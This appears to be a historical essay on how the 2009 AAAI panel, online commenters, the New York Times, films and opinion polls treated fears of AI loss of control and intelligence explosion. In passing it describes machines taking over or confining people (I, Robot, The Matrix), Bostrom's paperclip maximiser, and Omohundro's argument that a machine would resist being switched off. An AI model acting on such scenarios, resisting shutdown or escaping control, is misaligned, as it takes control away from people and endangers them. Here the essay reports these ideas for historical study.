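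A man who expected an intelligence explosion had led the group that reported "overall skepticism" about one. Fortnow thought it would never happen, because he believed no machine could match people's self-awareness and way of reasoning. Most of his commenters argued about this claim. One compared him to nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Another worked out how many steps a computer might need to simulate a brain, but admitted he was only partly serious.

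When readers of a blog on the theory of computation discussed a newspaper article about losing control of machines, hardly any of them mentioned danger. They mainly wanted to know whether the machines were possible. The closest anyone came to mentioning control was in a list of differences between brains and computers, which included the fact that "computers can be turned off".

Readers elsewhere were also unimpressed. One Slashdot commenter thought somebody would break any rule scientists made. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *How would it be, for example…* (2009) objected that there was no evidence that a rule-based process could "wake up". That may be right, but Bostrom's paperclip machine would be just as dangerous without waking up.

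### The missing argument

In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked the panel, Kurzweil, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Hibbard expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. He conceded that people might not have to fear losing control of the machines, but he feared the people who would own them. He foresaw mass unemployment, robot armies that kept dictators in power, and a society where the rich could buy bigger brains and use them to get richer. He wanted a public debate about these dangers and thought soothing statements would discourage it.

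Other critics complained that the panel had stated a conclusion without giving its argument. McAllester's group had said that researchers should share the reasons for their comfort, but the interim report contains almost none. About a year after the report appeared, someone wrote to McAllester to find out what mainstream researchers thought of the risk and whether there had been any progress in sharing those reasons. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording. He thought that an AI chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed", and added that he was trying his "very hardest to make it happen".

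He did not point to any published reasons. His answer also shows how much disagreement the word "overall" left out. Like Moravec in 2000, he accepted the forecast and looked forward to it. Horvitz was less sure. On American public radio in January 2011, he said that expecting one of his laboratory's virtual receptionists to lead to something that took over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 by itself. When the reporter asked whether the Singularity was therefore ridiculous, Horvitz said no and that he had "mixed feelings" about it.

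A supporter of the Singularity Institute posted a link to that programme, and *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI* (arundelo, 2011) drew comments from people guessing why AAAI kept its distance from the institute. One thought the institute probably looked to AAAI like "a bunch of amateur upstarts" who were frightening people about everyone else's work when money for ambitious AI research was already hard to get. Another thought that putting "Singularity" in a charity's name was a poor way to get academics to take it seriously. The commenters were outsiders, but Selman's later account partly matches their guesses.

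The panel seems never to have published its final report, which might have answered the critics. The book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), which still says that the panel had not issued the final one. In 2026 AAAI's website has only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena.

The book's editors printed two replies. Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at waiting so long for a breakthrough. He argued that one might come fairly soon, perhaps from brain-inspired methods such as "deep machine learning". He warned that dismissing human-level AI might turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge wrote the other reply, and was surprisingly relaxed given that he had written about human extinction in 1993. He agreed with much of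 the report, especially on helping people and machines to work together. He thought no one needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the Singularity, because more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons.

Horvitz and panel member Thomas Dietterich later gave a reason for the scepticism in print. In January 2015, when Dietterich was president of AAAI, they wrote *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) for a computing research blog. In October they published *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), where they said that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about computational complexity.

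Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a planner has to choose among twenty projects, and the only way to find the best combination is to try every combination. Each project can be in or out, so the number of combinations is twenty 2s multiplied together, or about a million. Adding one more project doubles the work. A machine a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more projects in the same time, since ten doublings make 1,024. If designing a better mind is like this, each improvement would yield less than the one before, and the chain reaction would die out.

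The argument has merit and fits Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeoff, but it has two weaknesses. First, many problems that are hopeless to solve perfectly are fairly easy to solve well, and people manage to plan their lives without trying every combination. Second, a machine would only need to get well ahead of people to be dangerous, not approach any theoretical limit, and nobody has shown that people are near the limit. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves admitted that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility deeply, and that machines that redesigned themselves might still make "significant jumps" in ability.

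That admission, six years after Asilomar, shows how the panel reached its view. Its members had heard of the danger, spent months on a study that included it, and doubted it, so it would be unfair to call them flippant. But they based their dismissal on discussion among experts and on their sense of how slowly the field was moving. They did not produce the kind of study they would have expected from a colleague who claimed to have proved something about algorithms.

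A panelist could reply that the burden of proof was on the people predicting an explosion, who had also done almost no formal work. That would be a good reason to remain unconvinced, but a weaker reason to start a campaign of reassurance. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who was not on the panel, said that building a reasonably intelligent machine was so enormously difficult that making it friendly would be relatively easy. Many researchers probably agreed. That may be true, but making the machine friendly could be much easier than building it and still be too hard to do in time.

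### What the panelists said later

Selman described the mood at Asilomar in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on dangers from technology. He recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". The panelists had felt that the warnings about the risk, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped.

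This account is frank but not quite accurate about where the warnings came from. Good had worked on computers with Turing, Omohundro was a computer scientist, and the field's own textbook discussed the problem. But if the panelists associated the worry with futurists and film-makers, that would help explain why they wrote so little about the arguments in their report.

Selman wrote that, about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. Thrun's car had driven across the desert more or less blind in 2005. Researchers had spent decades on programs for planning and reasoning that assumed someone else would supply a description of the world, and now neural networks could supply one. Selman noted that the experts had not predicted this, and that many had moved away from neural networks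 before the networks began to work.

Researchers had mainly changed their minds about how soon very capable machines might arrive. None of the reasons on Selman's list is a new argument about whether such machines would be safe. This suggests that the comfort of 2009 had depended heavily on believing, as the voters at Dartmouth had in 2006, that the machines were far away. Even after the change, Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could reduce the danger by containing their experiments, but a technique for recognising faces is much harder to contain. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems. One possibility he listed, crediting Stuart Russell, was "Friendly AI by design", which used Yudkowsky's phrase.

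Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel had raised more questions than anyone could answer in a single setting. To continue the inquiry, he persuaded Stanford University to host a programme that would produce a report every five years for a century. Loss of control is one of eighteen topics in his memo. He asked whether such disasters were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand "a dangerous superintelligence".

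In 2009 the panel recommended telling people that these outcomes were unlikely, but by 2014 its founder was treating them as an open question. He still expected delays in putting useful AI into hospitals and cars to do more harm than the problems people worried about, and he feared that premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable research. He also wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", which would allow for a study that mainly reassured people. Dietterich and Horvitz took much the same position in 2015. They judged the risk of losing control to be perhaps very small and far in the future, but called for deeper study of it and for safety measures if the study found a significant danger.

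Other panelists did not change their views. Ng became well known for comparing fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Dietterich called for research but had not become worried, as his later complaint about the AI Impacts survey shows.

AAAI later set up another presidential panel, and this one finished its work. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a group of 24 experienced researchers, including Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich, who worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025 and asked the wider field for its opinions. Their report (AAAI, 2025) covers seventeen topics, with one chapter on ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* focused on researchers' doubts about whether current methods would lead to human-level AI.

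## Newspapers, films and public polls

The AAAI panel believed that ordinary people were growing anxious about AI, but it cited no poll. Nobody seems to have polled a random sample of the public about superintelligent AI between 2000 and 2009. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists 45 high-quality surveys, beginning with one that Monmouth University carried out in 2015. Monmouth's pollsters went back to 1987 for an earlier result to compare with their own.

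Nobody knows what share of the public worried about losing control of AI in 2005. We have to infer it from newspaper coverage, polls on related subjects, and polls taken before and after the decade.

### What pollsters asked about instead

Pollsters were more interested in jobs. In eight surveys between 1983 and 2003, the National Science Foundation asked Americans whether "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". Zhang and Dafoe repeated the question in 2018, replacing "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI", and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). This time 27% agreed, 12 percentage points fewer than in 2003, which implies that about 39% agreed then. Roughly half disagreed both times.

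Many Americans therefore expected machines to destroy more jobs than they created, but few had seen it happen near them. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of such questions, cites a 2008 survey in which only 16% of full-time workers who used a computer at work had heard of computers or automation replacing jobs at their own workplace in the previous three years. Neither question measured worry about losing control of machines, since a machine can replace a worker and still do what the employer wants.

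Pollsters also asked about the other two technologies on Bill Joy's list. The National Science Board, which oversees the foundation, covered the benefits and harms of genetic engineering in its 2004 review of public attitudes. Its later table, *Public assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2018), begins in 2006, when 40% of Americans thought the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the harms and 9% thought the opposite. By 2008, five years after Congress passed an act on nanotechnology, the share expecting more harm was still 9%, and the share who said they didn't know had risen from 32% to 40%. It would be surprising if more people had formed an opinion of superintelligence.

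Interviewers for Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, visited people at home in 32 countries in January and February 2005 to ask about science and technology. Times Higher Education (2005) reported that people had a "very positive and optimistic" view of what science could do for medicine, the quality of life and future generations. This doesn't show much about AI, because someone can like science in general and still be afraid of one invention. Eurobarometer later asked about robots. According to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*, 70% of people had a positive view of them in 2012 and 64% in the next survey.

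People could also be gloomy about the future without thinking of machines. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) describes a 2005 survey in which 1,000 Australians chose between two views of the coming century. Two thirds chose a world heading for crisis because of population growth, environmental damage, new diseases and conflict, while less than a quarter chose one in which economic and technological development would bring peace and prosperity. Technology appeared only in the hopeful option, so neither option suited people who feared it.

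### Tonn's survey of human extinction

Bruce Tonn, a political scientist at the University of Tennessee, reported in *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (2009) that 45% of almost 600 people in a web survey believed humans would become extinct. This figure has very little to do with AI, so it is poor evidence that people in the 2000s were worried about it.

Between January and April 2004, 572 people filled in the survey, according to Tonn and Conrad's *Thinking About the Future* (2007). The researchers sent the web address to their own email contacts and to mailing lists and asked people to pass it on, much as Pew did with its internet experts two years later. Three quarters of respondents lived in the United States, and 44.5% had a postgraduate degree. Tonn and Conrad warned that the percentages described only their sample.

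The question was "Do you believe that humankind will become extinct?", with no time frame, and respondents could answer only yes or no. Someone who knows that the sun will eventually burn out could say yes without being worried. Many of those who said yes were thinking of 500 to 1,000 years from now, while others thought it would take 5,000 years or more. In 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked representative samples in four English-speaking countries about the next hundred years, and 24% thought there was at least an even chance that humans would be wiped out in that time.

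The extinction question did not name AI or any other cause, and Tonn and Conrad do not mention AI anywhere in their paper. Their other results suggest that few respondents were thinking of it, because respondents rated humankind as dealing more responsibly with new technologies than with any other issue they were asked about. On a scale from 1 (very responsibly) to 4 (not at all), new technologies averaged 2.08, compared with 2.58 for peace and security, 2.73 for global warming and 2.80 for energy.

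In Tonn and Conrad's survey, the median respondent disagreed that change was happening too fast for humanity to control, and the average answer was slightly on the side of disagreement. Tonn and Conrad write that respondents did believe this, but these figures, which come from their own table, don't support that claim.

The survey suggests one reason people might not have worried about superintelligence even if they had heard of it. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) reports that the median respondent thought of a point ten years away on hearing the word "future", and that respondents could not picture the future beyond 15 to 20 years. For somebody answering in 2004, that limit fell around 2020, long before the date Kurzweil had given for the Singularity.

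### Thirty years of the New York Times

Newspapers, unlike the polls, provide a continuous record. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, later worked with Ethan Fast of Stanford University to study how the New York Times had written about AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), they collected more than 3 million articles that the newspaper had published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in total.

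They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 15 cents to read a paragraph. Three people read each paragraph, rated how much it had to do with AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, and ticked on a list any hopes or concerns it expressed. One concern on the list was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz explained with examples from films.

A study of thirty years of the Times found only 231 mentions of loss of control of AI, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs it examined. That averages under eight a year, so even a regular reader could have gone a long time without coming across the idea.

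Even 231 is probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers marked it as expressing the concern. To test this rule, they checked every paragraph that at least one reader had marked for a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about 81% did express it. Requiring two readers to agree eliminated the false alarms but lost 41% of the genuine cases, and requiring all three lost 82%. They accepted some false alarms rather than lose so much of a small collection.

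If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine, and a two-vote rule would have found only about 110 of them. But nobody tested the rule on loss of control, which readers may have found harder to recognise than a killer drone. The one-vote rule may also have missed some mentions. Fast and Horvitz report that it missed none, but they checked only paragraphs that at least one reader had ticked, so they could not have found mentions that all three readers overlooked. They acknowledge that the share of mentions the rule found is lower than they report.

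Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. This is weaker evidence of calm than it seems, because an article could count as optimistic for reporting a breakthrough that would alarm someone like Yudkowsky. An article could also count as pessimistic for complaining that AI was making no progress, which would reassure anyone afraid of superintelligence.

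Fast and Horvitz report that the share of AI articles mentioning loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. They show the yearly shares only in a chart and give no figures for 2000 to 2009. Each year's share is based on so few articles that two or three could produce a peak, and Fast and Horvitz warn that some of their data are sparse. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the fear rose or fell between, say, 2003 and 2006.

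The newspaper evidence is clearer for AI in general. The share of articles that discussed AI was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Horvitz told the Times that year that something new had been happening for five to eight years, but the big change in his own data came after his panel met. Fast and Horvitz are unsure what caused the rise. They note that it followed progress in deep learning and the front-page story about the panel, and they quote that story as an example of the fear of losing control of AI.

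The subjects covered alongside AI also changed. The Times labels its articles with keywords, and Fast and Horvitz looked for keywords that appeared with AI much more often than chance would predict. Their examples for 2000 to 2004 include vacuum cleaners, drones, military vehicles, dolls, the Segway scooter, nanotechnology and longevity. Those for 2005 to 2009 include search engines, voice recognition, games and GPS. "Doomsday" first appears among the examples for 2010 to 2015, alongside driverless vehicles and computer vision.

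These lists are only samples, and a keyword could qualify with as few as two AI articles, so the absence of "doomsday" before 2010 doesn't prove that nobody wrote about it. But the lists fit the other evidence. Early in the decade, people were still writing about nanotechnology and longevity, favourite subjects of Joy and Kurzweil. By the middle of the decade, newspapers mostly covered AI as a practical tool for tasks such as finding a restaurant.

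The Times is also only one newspaper, and most Americans didn't read it. To see whether the same trend existed elsewhere, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise fear of losing control of AI and ran it on Reddit comments. The trends matched, but the comments were from 2010 to 2015, so they don't confirm the trend for earlier years.

### What people learned at the cinema

Far more people encountered the idea of superintelligent AI in films than in newspapers. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have defeated humanity in a war and keep people in pods, where they dream that they lead normal lives. *A.I.* (2001) is about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him. Humans have died out by the end, but the robots that outlast them are gentle and somewhat regret the loss. In *I, Robot* (2004), a computer whose job is to protect people decides that they are a danger to themselves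 and orders its robots to lock them in their homes.

Americans remembered these stories. In CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), 27% chose *I, Robot* as the best film about AI from a list, 18% chose *The Terminator* and 9% chose *A.I.* One in five had seen none of the films on the list. Some respondents may have seen *I, Robot* on television long after it came out, but most adults in 2005 had probably come across a story about machines taking over.

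This makes it unlikely that people were completely unaware of the idea, but they could know the story without knowing the argument. In *The Terminator* the machines are enemies, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that the danger depends on computers coming to hate us. *I, Robot* is closer to Bostrom's argument, because its computer has no malice and is pursuing the goal that people gave it, but a viewer could easily miss this in an action film.

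The films probably worried some people and made the danger easier for others to laugh at. The chairs of the AAAI panel blamed novels and films for much of the public's fear, while the internet experts in Pew's survey mostly brought up *The Terminator* to explain why they were not afraid. No poll from the decade compares people who had seen the films with people who hadn't. Even such a poll would not show whether the films changed people's views, because people who already find robots frightening may be more likely to watch them.

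The link between AI and science fiction in the Times was strongest in the early 1990s, before any of these three films came out, so the films do not seem to have made journalists treat AI as fiction more than before. In 1987, 39% of Americans polled by Cambridge Reports said AI would do more harm than good. The films of 1999 to 2004 can't have caused those doubts, although older films might have.

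By 2016 the robot uprising was at least a standard joke. When CBS asked people where they would hide from a robot army, 32% chose a military base, the most popular answer, and 14% said they would welcome their new robot overlords. CBS also asked about putting an off button on every device with AI. 68% called it a good idea, 13% said it wasn't necessary, and 15% said it would be pointless because the machines would just turn themselves back on. That last answer matches part of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, though the people who gave it had very likely never heard of him.

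### The first direct polls

In the spring of 2015, Monmouth asked a random sample of 1,005 American adults by telephone how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen percent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, or 44% in all. Another 28% were not too worried and 27% not worried at all.

In the ten years since the mid-2000s, well-known people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned about AI in the news, so we can't assume that 44% would have given the same answers in 2005. But the warnings explain only part of the result, because 47% of people who had heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI were worried, compared with 44% of those who said they had heard a lot. People who had missed the news must have got their worry from somewhere else, and most of the other possible sources already existed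 in 2005.

Monmouth's respondents may have formed their opinions during the phone interview. Three in ten had not heard of the term "artificial intelligence" before the interviewer used it. The interviewer defined it in a sentence, then asked whether it would hurt jobs, and asked about armed drones that choose which buildings to attack and machines that look after nuclear power plants. The question about human existence came after these. Some respondents may have become much more nervous between the first question and the seventh.

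Education made a much bigger difference to how worried people were than knowledge of AI did. Among people with no more than a high school education, 54% were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. The surveys of the 2000s mostly reached highly educated people, because researchers recruited through mailing lists and conferences. If the same gap existed then, members of the general public may have been more likely to say they were worried than the people surveyed.

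CBS's 2016 poll had a similar sample of 1,021 adults. About two thirds thought human intelligence was the greater threat to humanity, and 30% thought artificial intelligence was. This looks quite different from Monmouth's result but doesn't contradict it, because someone could be very worried about AI and still think that people, who have nuclear weapons, were the greater threat.

### Comparing then with now

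Monmouth's 2015 poll repeated a question from the 1987 one, and its pollsters used their questions again in January 2023, a couple of months after the release of ChatGPT. This gives the only figures on either side of the 2000s that come from the same wording:

| Answer | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
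| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | no figure | 44% | 55% |

The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good hardly changed in 36 years. Unless it rose or fell sharply in between and then returned to about the same level, about four in ten would also have held that view in 2005. That is probably the best possible estimate of public opinion in the mid-2000s.

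This is still an estimate of something vague, because the question asked what would happen if scientists "really were able" to develop computers with AI, and people could have answered it while thinking about unemployment. The question about human existence is much closer to the danger that Vinge and Bostrom described. The share who were worried about that rose by 11 points in eight years, but nobody knows what it was before 2015.

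It is also easy to tell a pollster that you are worried. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine ways the human race might end. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, and pandemics and climate change were a little above half. But 25% were concerned about an alien invasion, so perhaps a quarter of the public will express concern about almost any disaster a pollster mentions. Before naming any causes, YouGov had also asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned, fewer than the 46% later concerned about AI alone. Asking about a specific cause drew more concern, the same effect of detail found in the surveys of AI researchers.

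When pollsters ask for probabilities, the answers vary even more. In two polls on AI Impacts' list from the first half of 2023, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The median American in one poll said 1% within the next hundred years, while the median in the other was 15% by 2100. The first pollster offered six answers, of which 1% was the third lowest, and this probably nudged people towards small numbers. The two polls were only a few months apart and still differed this much, so it would be unwise to read much into a difference between one of them and the 5% that people at the Oxford conference gave in 2008.

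The public has also tended to expect advanced AI sooner than researchers did. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, the median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Twelve percent expected such machines to be extremely bad for humanity, possibly to the point of extinction. If ordinary people were calm in the 2000s, it may not have been because they thought human-level AI was far away, as many researchers did, though the survey only shows what people thought in 2018.

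Pollsters now ask about AI often. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that surveys a few American adults every day, and by 31 May 2026 it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people. It tracks support for further development of AI, which is different from fear of AI, because people may oppose it to protect their jobs or support it despite the danger. In a recent Quinnipiac poll that Marist cites, 56% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 69% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) describes the public as leaning towards seeing AI as a risk rather than a benefit, and Americans were leaning the same way in 1987.
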